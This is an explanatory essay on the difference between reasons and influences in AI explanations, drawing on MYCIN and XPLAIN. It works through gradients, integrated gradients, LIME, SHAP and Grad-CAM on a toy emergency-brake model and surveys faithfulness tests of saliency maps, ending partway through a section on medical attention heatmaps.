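# Justifying AI decisions with reasons versus showing which inputs influenced them

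## How does an influence differ from a reason?

An explanation of an AI system's decision can report influences or give reasons. Influences are the inputs, rules or calculations that led the system to its output. Reasons are considerations that support the decision, whether or not they played any part in producing it. Everyday usage mixes the two. *Asking Why in AI* notes that a common definition of "explanation" is a reason or justification for an action or belief. The difference matters most to the person who has to act on the output. A doctor looking at a recommended dose, for example, can have a complete and accurate report of the influences and still not know whether the dose is right.

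### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN was a program that researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections. It applied if-then rules that its builders had drawn from medical experts. One rule barred tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under 8. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct.

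In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) wrote out the missing medical steps. The drug settles in a young child's growing bones and discolours the teeth, turning the permanent ones black. This is an undesirable change in the body, so the doctor should not give the drug. MYCIN contained none of these steps. It held the age limit and the prohibition, which were enough to give the right advice in ordinary cases.

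MYCIN could explain why it asked a question. If a physician typed WHY in reply, the program showed which rule needed the answer and which goal that rule served. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. Typing WHY three times leads the user back through three rules, the last of which treats steroid medication, in a patient with bacterial meningitis, as evidence for *E. coli* and two other organisms. The trace accurately describes what the program did. The rule makes medical sense because steroids weaken the body's control over bacteria that normally live in it, but MYCIN could not explain this because the program did not contain that information.

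Some of the influences on MYCIN had no reason behind them. The program tried the rules bearing on a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. When MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, it did so only because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. This worried Clancey, who wanted to use MYCIN to teach medical students, because a student could easily mistake the order of the questions for a diagnostic strategy.

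Knowing the reason for a rule also lets a person judge when to break it. Clancey imagines a young patient whose infection may be fatal. A doctor who knows that the age rule for tetracycline only protects the child's teeth may decide to prescribe the drug anyway. A trace showing that the rule fired does not help with that decision.

### A program that kept its reasons

William Swartout found the same gap at MIT in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not far above the helpful one. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows ask questions aloud as they ran the program. They asked about its methods, such as how it calculated a target level, but they also asked for justifications. When one user asked why the program proposed a temporary cut in the dose, Swartout had to explain himself that the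 patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

The program's explanation routines could not have given the medical reason for a step, because they only translated its code into English. When a user asked why the program needed the level of calcium in the blood, it printed that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium as a step in beginning therapy. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. The programmer had used the medical knowledge to write the code but had not included it in the program.

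His remedy was to have one program write the other and keep a record of how it did so. The system, XPLAIN, drew on two separate stores of knowledge. A "domain model" held facts, for example that low potassium and high calcium each raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, as does too much digitalis. A set of "domain principles" held methods, for example that a doctor should give less of a drug to a patient who has some condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes how an automatic programmer combined the two:

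1. It started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke this into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity.
2. It chose a principle suited to that goal and searched the domain model for every condition that fitted the principle's pattern. Low potassium and high calcium both fitted.
3. It wrote a step for each match: if the patient has this condition, reduce the dose.
4. It carried on until only basic operations such as arithmetic remained, and it saved the whole tree of goals, together with the facts that had matched. Swartout calls this record the refinement structure.

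When a user asked why the program asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN went back up that tree. It printed the goal, then the causal facts that had matched the principle, then the resulting instruction to lower the dose. The user got a short medical argument, which was also why the step was in the program. The reason matched the influence because Swartout had designed the system that way.

Writing the knowledge down also exposed a mistake. The old program counted myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, among the conditions that make a patient more sensitive to digitalis, and it reduced the dose for that reason. Myxedema did not fit the pattern in the new domain principle, so Swartout returned to the medical literature. He found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, which makes the drug build up in the body. Myxedema therefore belonged in the calculation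 of excretion, not in the list of sensitivities. The old trace correctly showed that myxedema lowered the dose, but it did not include the mistaken medical reason, so readers could not check that reason.

XPLAIN's justifications also had gaps, because the developer supplied the numerical weights that the finished program needed. XPLAIN's record could show why raised calcium calls for less digitalis, but not why the program should multiply the dose by 0.8.

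Clancey came to think that a record like this does less to show that a rule is correct than he had once supposed. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that he had viewed a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. By then he preferred to call it a design rationale, an account of why the builders made the model this way, whose purpose is to help improve the next version. He argues that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change, and that a good rationale should cite the shortcomings that the previous model showed in use.

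His earlier article gives a supporting example. Medical students had long learned that "bacteria eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine points to bacterial meningitis. Biological research discredited the explanation, but the rule remained useful. A rule can therefore be sound even if its justification is false, and a neat justification is not proof that the rule is sound. A stated justification still gives people a claim they can look up, which is how Swartout caught the error about myxedema.

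### Models, features and justifications

People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, but most current AI systems get their behaviour from training. A model is a function that turns inputs into an output, and in machine learning a training procedure fits that function to examples. A feature is one of the inputs, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. The output can be, for example, a label, a score or an action. Researchers often call any such output a "decision", a usage that *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) explicitly adopts, and the word does not imply that the model deliberated.

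A trained model usually has no readable rules that a trace could print. Its internal state may consist of millions of interdependent values, as *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out, and people may be unable to follow the full basis of its decisions. Researchers therefore often use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure explains a model that has already been trained. Feature attribution, a large family of these procedures, gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output.

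Like MYCIN's trace, those numbers describe influence without justifying the decision. But the justification is harder to recover than it was in 1982. The tetracycline rule was based on medical knowledge that Clancey could find. A training procedure keeps whatever pattern predicts the answer in its examples, and there may be no good reason behind that pattern.

Swartout used "justification" to mean an account of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of the field, and the word has kept roughly that meaning. The usual modern definition comes from a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton. A justification "explains why a decision is a good one", and may or may not do so by explaining how the system made the decision. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) quote this definition in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* as typical of how many AI researchers think.

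Suppose a model labels a scan as showing a fracture, and a radiologist points out the break on the scan. She has justified the label, even if nothing in her argument describes what went on inside the model. Such justifications can be useful in practice. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, generated written justifications from knowledge of the subject matter, for readers with no training in machine learning, and found that these significantly helped people decide correctly whether a prediction was accurate. But the radiologist's argument covers only this scan and doesn't help predict what the model will do with the next one.

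Reasons are the material from which people build justifications. Knoks and Slavkovik use the example of someone deciding whether to give money to Doctors Without Borders. That people are dying for want of a doctor counts in favour of giving. That the doctors are on average 179 cm tall does not. Reasons also have weights, and one can outweigh another without cancelling it: in Clancey's case of the dangerously ill child, the harm to the teeth is still a reason against tetracycline, and the threat to the child's life is a stronger reason for it. (Whether a model can itself have reasons is a separate dispute.)

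### An emergency brake

A model small enough to read at a glance makes the distinction easier to hold on to. Take an emergency brake in a car, with three features that are each either on (1) or off (0):

- x1: the sensors detect an obstacle
- x2: the closing speed, at which the gap to the obstacle is shrinking, is high
- x3: the road is wet

The brake fires if x1 is on and at least one of x2 and x3 is on:

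brake = x1 AND (x2 OR x3)

Of the eight possible combinations of inputs, three fire the brake: obstacle and high speed, obstacle and wet road, and all three together.

Suppose the brake fires with x1 and x3 on and x2 off. An explanation that lists x1 and x3 is a complete report of influence, since anyone can check it against the formula, but it does not yet justify braking. Braking is justified only if the detection is correct, meaning that something solid is in the car's path and not a shadow or a plastic bag. The danger must also be near enough that waiting would be worse, and there must be an acceptable standard for weighing a likely collision against the harm that hard braking can do to passengers or to a driver close behind.

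The point about distance rests on physics that the formula leaves out. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, a car needs roughly v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where v is its speed in m/s, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). With illustrative values for μ of 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs about 16 metres to stop in the dry and 29 in the wet. If a stationary obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car has about 14 metres to spare on the dry road but only about one on the wet road. This difference explains why a wet road can be a reason to brake at once, just as the harm to teeth and bones explains the tetracycline rule.

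The same calculation shows where the rule goes wrong. At 2 metres per second, walking pace or a little above, the car can stop on the wet road in about half a metre. With the obstacle still 30 metres away, x1 and x3 are on, so the car brakes hard even though doing so is pointless. The list of influences is exactly the same as when braking is urgent.

### Three questions about one decision

Anyone looking at an explanation of a decision can ask three things about it.

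**What influenced the output?** For the brake the formula settles this. For a large trained model it is a matter for investigation.

An explanation of what influenced an output is faithful if it correctly describes what the output depended on. A plausible explanation looks convincing to a person but may not be faithful.

**Is the decision sound?** A sound decision has the support of true premises and acceptable standards. Turning out well is not enough.

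Whether an explanation is faithful, whether the decision was sound, and whether it turned out well are separate questions. Suppose a car is moving fast on a dry road when its sensors mistake a shadow for an obstacle. The car brakes automatically, and the dashboard shows "obstacle, high speed". This explanation is faithful to what triggered the brake, but the decision is unsound because there is nothing to hit. If a child runs into the road a second later, the braking turns out well but is still unsound, because nothing true supported it at the time.

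Now suppose the obstacle is real and close, the speed is high, the road is dry, and the dashboard shows "obstacle, wet road". The decision to brake is sound, but the explanation is unfaithful. A driver who can see a stopped lorry ahead has good reason to be glad the car braked, and she may well believe the message too.

A decision can be right even when it is made for the wrong reason. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a donor who gives to Doctors Without Borders because most of the doctors have brown eyes. Giving is right, but the doctors' eye color is not a good reason to do it. A trained model can make a similar mistake by relying on a spurious feature, an input that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. For example, the brake's obstacle detector might have learned from pictures in which nearly every obstacle was a car with its tail lights on, so that it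 now responds to red lights. Behind a stopped car at dusk, it switches x1 on and the brake fires. Braking is the right response because the stopped car is close, so a driver who checked only that decision would find nothing wrong with it. The fault is that the detector switches x1 on in response to red lights, and it shows when the driver's car approaches an unlit trailer and x1 stays off.

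## What does an attribution score say?

The brake's obstacle detector is a trained network, so nobody can read it as they can read the brake's formula, but engineers can compute a feature attribution for it. For an image, they usually draw the scores as a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. Five widely used methods compute the scores differently, and each supports a different statement about the model.

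### Input gradients

A gradient lists, for each input, how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. An image classifier computes a score for every label on its list, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the gradient of one such class score with respect to every pixel. They began from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

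S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of the class score S at I₀

One run of back-propagation, the routine that training also uses to find gradients, produces the whole of w. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value for each pixel (the largest of the three colour channels) and drew the result as a map. Dropping the sign means that a pixel whose brightening would lower the score looks the same as one whose brightening would raise it. They expected the strongest pixels to lie on the object, which is a reasonable guess about networks but no part of the calculation. The map itself supports only this: *starting from this exact image, a very small change to this pixel would move the class score more than the same change to that one.*

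The brake example shows how narrow that statement is. The brake's inputs are only on or off, so it has no gradient, but the formula x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3) gives the same output at all eight combinations and also has values in between. When there is an obstacle, the closing speed is high and the road is wet, all three inputs equal 1. The gradient is then 1 for the obstacle and 0 for both speed and wetness. Either speed or wetness is enough to complete the condition, so a small change to one makes no difference while the other is fully on. Yet the brake would not have fired with both off.

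### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard such zeros as a defect. Their example has one input and the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

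Their remedy is to collect gradients along the way:

1. Choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of anything to detect. For images this is often a completely black picture.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, and compute the gradient at points along the line. Between 20 and 300 points are usually enough.
3. For each feature, average those gradients and multiply by the distance the feature has travelled.

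In symbols, the score of feature i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For the smoothed brake, from a baseline with everything off, the obstacle gets 2/3 and speed and wetness get 1/6 each.

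The choice of baseline affects every score. A feature that already sits at its baseline value travels no distance, so against a black baseline a black pixel scores exactly zero, however much the network depends on that pixel being black. What a user may conclude is: *on the straight line from this baseline to this input, the changes in this feature account for this much of the change in output.*

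### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which requires only the ability to run a model, whereas computing gradients requires access to its internals.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies by switching random parts off: delete the words, or grey out the patches.
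3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a small number of parts. The coefficients are the scores.

If all eight on/off combinations of the brake count equally, the fitted formula is −0.25 + 0.75x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.25x3. It predicts 0.5 when there is an obstacle but the car is slow and the road dry, although the brake does not fire in that case. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though the user can measure how well the line fits. They also point out that the chosen parts can be the wrong ones. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as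 "retro", switching patches on and off will never reveal the reason, because the tone is in all of them.

A LIME coefficient supports a statement about an experiment: *among the altered copies that the program tried, with similar copies counting most, keeping this part raised the output by about this much in the best linear fit.*

An attribution score can be very useful to someone who knows the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The scores highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. LIME showed that these words influenced the classifier, but it was the people reading the scores who judged that a header word has no bearing on religion.

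### SHAP

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player's share, called the Shapley value, is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

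This requires a payoff for every incomplete group, or coalition, of features. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP uses an expected output: it fixes the known features at their actual values and averages over the unknown ones. Call that average v(S) for a coalition S. With M features in all, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

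where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves i out. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three features it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when S contains one of them.

Take the brake again with all three inputs on, and assume that the features are independent and each is on half the time. The coalition values are:

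| Known to be on | Expected output v |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.375 |
| x1 (obstacle) | 0.75 |
| x2 (high speed) | 0.5 |
| x3 (wet road) | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 |

The first value is 3/8 because three of the eight combinations fire the brake. Once the obstacle is known, only "slow and dry" prevents braking, which leaves 3/4. The scores follow:

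- φ1 = 1/3 (0.75 − 0.375) + 1/6 (1 − 0.5) + 1/6 (1 − 0.5) + 1/3 (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.458
- φ2 = 1/3 (0.5 − 0.375) + 1/6 (1 − 0.75) + 1/6 (0.5 − 0.5) + 1/3 (1 − 1) ≈ 0.083
- φ3 ≈ 0.083, by the same arithmetic with x2 and x3 exchanged

The scores add up to 0.625, the gap between the baseline of 0.375 and the output of 1. Computing them exactly takes eight coalition values for three features but more than a million for twenty, so software for models with many features estimates the scores from samples or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

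The score of 0.458 means that learning there is an obstacle raises the expected output by 0.458, averaged over every order in which someone could learn the three inputs, given a background in which each input is on half the time. The score depends on that background, and real cars do not meet obstacles half the time. If an obstacle is present in only 1% of moments and the rest stays the same, its score rises to about 0.91 and the other two each fall to about 0.04, even though neither the brake nor the situation on the road has changed.

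Four of the methods have now given four sets of scores to one decision:

| Method | Obstacle | High speed | Wet road | What it compares the input with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | inputs a tiny step away |
| Integrated gradients | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | everything off, reached in a straight line |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | all eight on/off combinations |
| SHAP | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 | inputs that are each on half the time |

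None of these is a miscalculation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the field and concluded that every attribution method makes assumptions, so anyone who reports scores should also report the choices that produced them.

All four rows also leave out something a driver or engineer might well want to know, namely which combinations are enough to trigger the brake. The SHAP scores cannot settle this even for someone who knows the baseline and the output. Imagine a second brake that computes

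(11x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 3) / 12

and fires whenever the result is above 0.5. With all inputs on, its output is 1, its baseline is 0.375, and its SHAP scores are again 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083. But an obstacle alone gives 8/12, so this brake fires for a slow car on a dry road and the original does not. Finding sufficient combinations takes a different calculation.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result of this kind in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start from all the functions the model might be, keep those that give the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They count the explanation as informative if this last step leaves a simpler collection, using a standard measure of how easily a collection of functions can fit random labels. Gradients fail this test when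 the model could be any differentiable function, but pass if the function is known to have gentle slopes and little curvature. SHAP passes for shallow decision trees, though not for decision trees in general. A developer who provides a score for one input therefore has to add something, such as a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

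### What the Shapley axioms settle

The case for SHAP rests on a theorem. Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the scores add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall.

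Once someone has chosen how to represent missing features, the Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. This is an advantage over LIME, whose usual weighting of its altered copies is chosen by judgement and whose scores can violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee worked out the one weighting under which a LIME-style regression returns the Shapley values, and it is quite different from the weightings people had picked by hand.

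Other axioms lead to other divisions, though. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), and the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole change to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation gives each feature half, because neither can raise the minimum while the other remains at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' claims of uniqueness, and they supply new sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

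The axioms settle how to share credit for an output but don't test whether the output is correct. When a fast car on a wet road brakes for a shadow, the scores are 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083, the same as for a stopped lorry. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) accept the axioms as meaningful sanity checks but object that these provide no standard for whether an explanation itself is correct or fit for its purpose.

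### Influence without evidence

People often read a positive score as evidence for the model's answer and a negative score as evidence against it. Haufe and colleagues show why this is a mistake with a model that makes no errors. Flipping one sign in their example gives a convenient version. Let y be the quantity to predict and n a disturbance, independent of each other and both zero on average. The model receives two features:

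x1 = y + n

x2 = n

The best model is f = x1 − x2, which removes the disturbance and recovers y exactly. Suppose y = 1 and n = 2, so x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the output is 1. For a linear model that treats its features as independent, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. That gives 1 × (3 − 0) = +3 for x1 and −1 × (2 − 0) = −2 for x2, which add up to the output.

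The feature x2 is pure disturbance, so someone who learns only that x2 = 2 knows no more about y than before, even though the −2 looks like evidence that y is low. The model uses x2 because it shows how much to subtract from x1. Statisticians call a feature that influences the output without being evidence for it a suppressor variable.

The score of −2 still correctly describes the function, because raising x2 alone lowers the output. In the process that produced the data, however, x2 never changes alone. If the disturbance grows from 2 to 3, x1 rises to 4 and x2 to 3. Both scores then grow in magnitude, to +4 and −3, although the output is still 1 and the true value has not changed.

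Dropping the assumption that inputs are independent shrinks the suppressor's score but does not remove it. Here x1 and x2 share the disturbance, and the conditional form of SHAP accounts for this by averaging only over values that fit the features already known. Suppose y and n follow normal distributions with equal variance. If we know only x1 = 3, the expected output is 1.5, because on average half of x1 is signal. If we know only x2, it is 0, and if we know both, it is 1. The scores are then 1.25 for x1 and −0.25 for x2, the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list both forms of SHAP, along with gradients, LIME and integrated gradients, among the methods that give credit to suppressors.

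In their medical example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model would use age to estimate a patient's normal pressure, so the attribution chart for an old patient might show age counting against the disease. A doctor who knows that the disease is equally common at all ages could easily decide that the model is faulty.

This weakens a hope that Ribeiro and colleagues expressed when they introduced LIME. In their illustration, a model predicts flu, LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against, and the doctor uses medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction. That check works if every feature with a large score ought to be a sign of the disease. With suppressors, features that an expert correctly regards as irrelevant can get large scores even when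 the model is sound. A large score for a patient's sex or race does not show on its own that the model uses it as a predictor, since the model may be removing its effect from some other measurement. This objection does not undermine the newsgroup example, because the counts in the training data show that "Posting" did go with the atheism label, which the LIME score alone would not have established.

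### Grad-CAM and the class activation map

Convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector, or channel, produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build a saliency map from the last of these grids, where the detectors tend to respond to whole parts of objects:

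1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every channel's grid.
2. Average each channel's gradients over the grid, which gives one weight per channel.
3. Multiply each channel's grid by its weight and add the grids together.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, then enlarge the coarse grid (14 by 14 cells in their examples) to the size of the image.

A bright area means that *at this position, the last detectors responded in a combination that, to a first approximation, raises the score for this label.*

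For one common design the relation between map and score is exact. In these networks the final grids go through global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid with its average, and then a linear layer, which computes the class score as a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant, the bias. Let A_k(u, v) be the response of channel k at position (u, v), on a grid with H rows and W columns. Let w_k be the channel's weight for the class in question, b the bias and z the class score. Then

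z = b + Σ_k w_k × [1/(HW) Σ_uv A_k(u, v)]

The order of addition makes no difference, so the sum over channels can go inside:

z − b = 1/(HW) Σ_uv [Σ_k w_k A_k(u, v)]

The expression in the last pair of brackets is the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Its average over the grid is the class score minus the bias. (Zhou and colleagues sum the responses rather than average them and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the score.) Grad-CAM gives the same picture for these networks, except that it sets negative values to zero. The gradient of z with respect to any cell of channel k is w_k/(HW), so Grad-CAM's channel weights are the linear layer's weights divided by a constant.

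For example, if a map has four cells with values 6, 2, 0 and −4, they average 1, and the class score is 1 plus the bias. Any network of this design with that score and bias must have a map that averages 1, whether or not the label is right. Grad-CAM would display the values as 6, 2, 0 and 0, up to a constant factor, which hides the cell that counted against the label.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that a saliency map of a medical image shows how the evidence for the score is distributed across the image, and is not an independent measurement of the decision. If the classifier's detectors respond to a harmless shadow as they would to pneumonia, that response both raises the score and brightens the map over the shadow. A radiologist who takes the bright patch as confirmation of the high score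 is therefore counting the same evidence twice.

However, the average does not show where the evidence lies, because the values 6, 2, 0 and −4 give the same score in any arrangement. A radiologist would have grounds to question a label of pneumonia if the map's brightest cell fell on the patient's shoulder.

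## When do post-hoc explanations misdescribe the model?

A radiologist who doubts a pneumonia label because the map highlights the patient's shoulder is assuming that the map is faithful, meaning that the shoulder actually raised the score. The algebra of a class activation map guarantees this, at least at the level of the network's last grids. Most methods have no such guarantee, and nobody has a correct map to compare them with. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, by changing the model or the image and checking whether the result is what they would expect if the map were faithful.

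### Randomizing the model

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a saliency map must therefore be sensitive to the weights if it is to help anyone debug the network. Their illustration is the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the explanation too. For a deep network, the test has three steps:

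1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights with random ones, either layer by layer from the output back to the input until none of the training is left, or in a single layer while the others stay as they were.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and compare the two.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, lists the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used for the comparison. One is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels by importance in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

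Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the image, which often produces a crisp outline of an object. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), its maps look similar throughout the test, even after all the network's weights have been randomized. Someone looking at such a map would still see the outline of a bird, although the network could no longer recognize birds.

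Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which leave nothing meaningful to learn. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces maps for a handwritten zero, and most methods produced nearly the same picture whether the network had trained on real labels or random ones. Only two of the methods fully passed both checks. For some methods, a similarity measure showed a clear difference between two maps that looked alike.

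A more serious criticism is that the test images give a map little to highlight, whatever the network has learned, because a handwritten digit is a few bright strokes on an empty background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports a version of the test that removes this problem by putting two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit, another learned to name the shape, and a third kept random weights. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the random network's maps. Guided backpropagation's original failure was therefore partly due to the pictures. A method that ignores the model still cannot explain it, but the test gives no grounds for preferring one of these two methods to the other.

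Passing the test also proves little, because a method that drew a different wrong map for every set of weights would pass. The test is more useful as a control within a larger study. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) found that in Grad-CAM maps, the ratio of brightness on the cancer to brightness elsewhere was 45% lower for dense breasts than for others. When he replaced the classifiers' weights with random ones, the gap disappeared, so it could not have come from the images and Grad-CAM's arithmetic alone.

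### Hiding what the map highlights

Deletion tests check whether a saliency map is faithful by hiding parts of the image while keeping the model fixed. If the map is faithful, hiding the patches it ranks highest should reduce the model's confidence faster than hiding patches at random. The tester hides patches from the most salient to the least, records the confidence after each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve, which should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so the area should be large for a faithful map.

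A tester who hides a patch of an image has to fill it with something, and the fill can itself affect the model's output. For instance, the brake's detector might classify a black square pasted onto a pale road as an obstacle, and the tester would then be measuring the effect of the square.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. Their classifier sorted breast MRI scans into three groups: no lesion, benign and malignant. It was a transformer, a network that divides its input into pieces and uses numbers called attention weights to set how much each piece draws on the others. They hid patches in four ways. The black and white fills lay well outside the range of brightness in the test scans. The third fill was the lowest brightness in the scan itself. The last, attention masking, stops the network from drawing on the hidden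 patches at all, so no fill is necessary. The deletion scores below are averages over the three groups, and lower is better:

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

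(Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging of gradients.)

Grad-CAM beats a random order by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.008 with black fill, where HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. The black-fill scores are all close to one third, the average confidence across three labels of a classifier that gives the same output for every image. This fits Poolpol and colleagues' explanation that the black patches are so unlike the training data that they disrupt the prediction regardless of their order. A tester who used only black fill could have concluded that every map in the table was worthless.

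A method can also score well partly because it is given the label to explain. Grad-CAM computes a map for one chosen label, whereas raw attention weights are the same for all labels. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three labels, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Their classifier was only 57% accurate, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better models.

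Attention masking works only on transformers, so Jaheen used ROAD for his convolutional networks. ROAD fills each hidden pixel with a value interpolated from its neighbours. Removing the most salient pixels first reduced the malignancy score more than removing the least salient first in 94% to 99% of the mammograms, depending on the method. The maps therefore carried some information about which pixels the classifiers used, although doing better than the reverse order is easier than finding all the pixels that matter.

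Two tests of an explanation method can disagree even when both track the model's output as pixels disappear in order of the scores the method gives them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared many methods on VGG16, a standard image classifier. Integrated gradients did worse than a random map on selectivity (4.84 versus 3.57, where lower is better) but better on pixel flipping (0.262 versus 0.203, where higher is better).

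### Heatmaps for chest X-rays

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and writes an answer. Developers of medical models often show a heatmap of the attention weights next to the answer, as if it marked the evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether it does for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma, and several other models.

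The first test compared the heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings in 637 X-rays. In the original MedGemma, the most attended patches covered the radiologists' box less (0.037) than they covered a box shifted to one side (0.042) or one placed at random far away (0.052).

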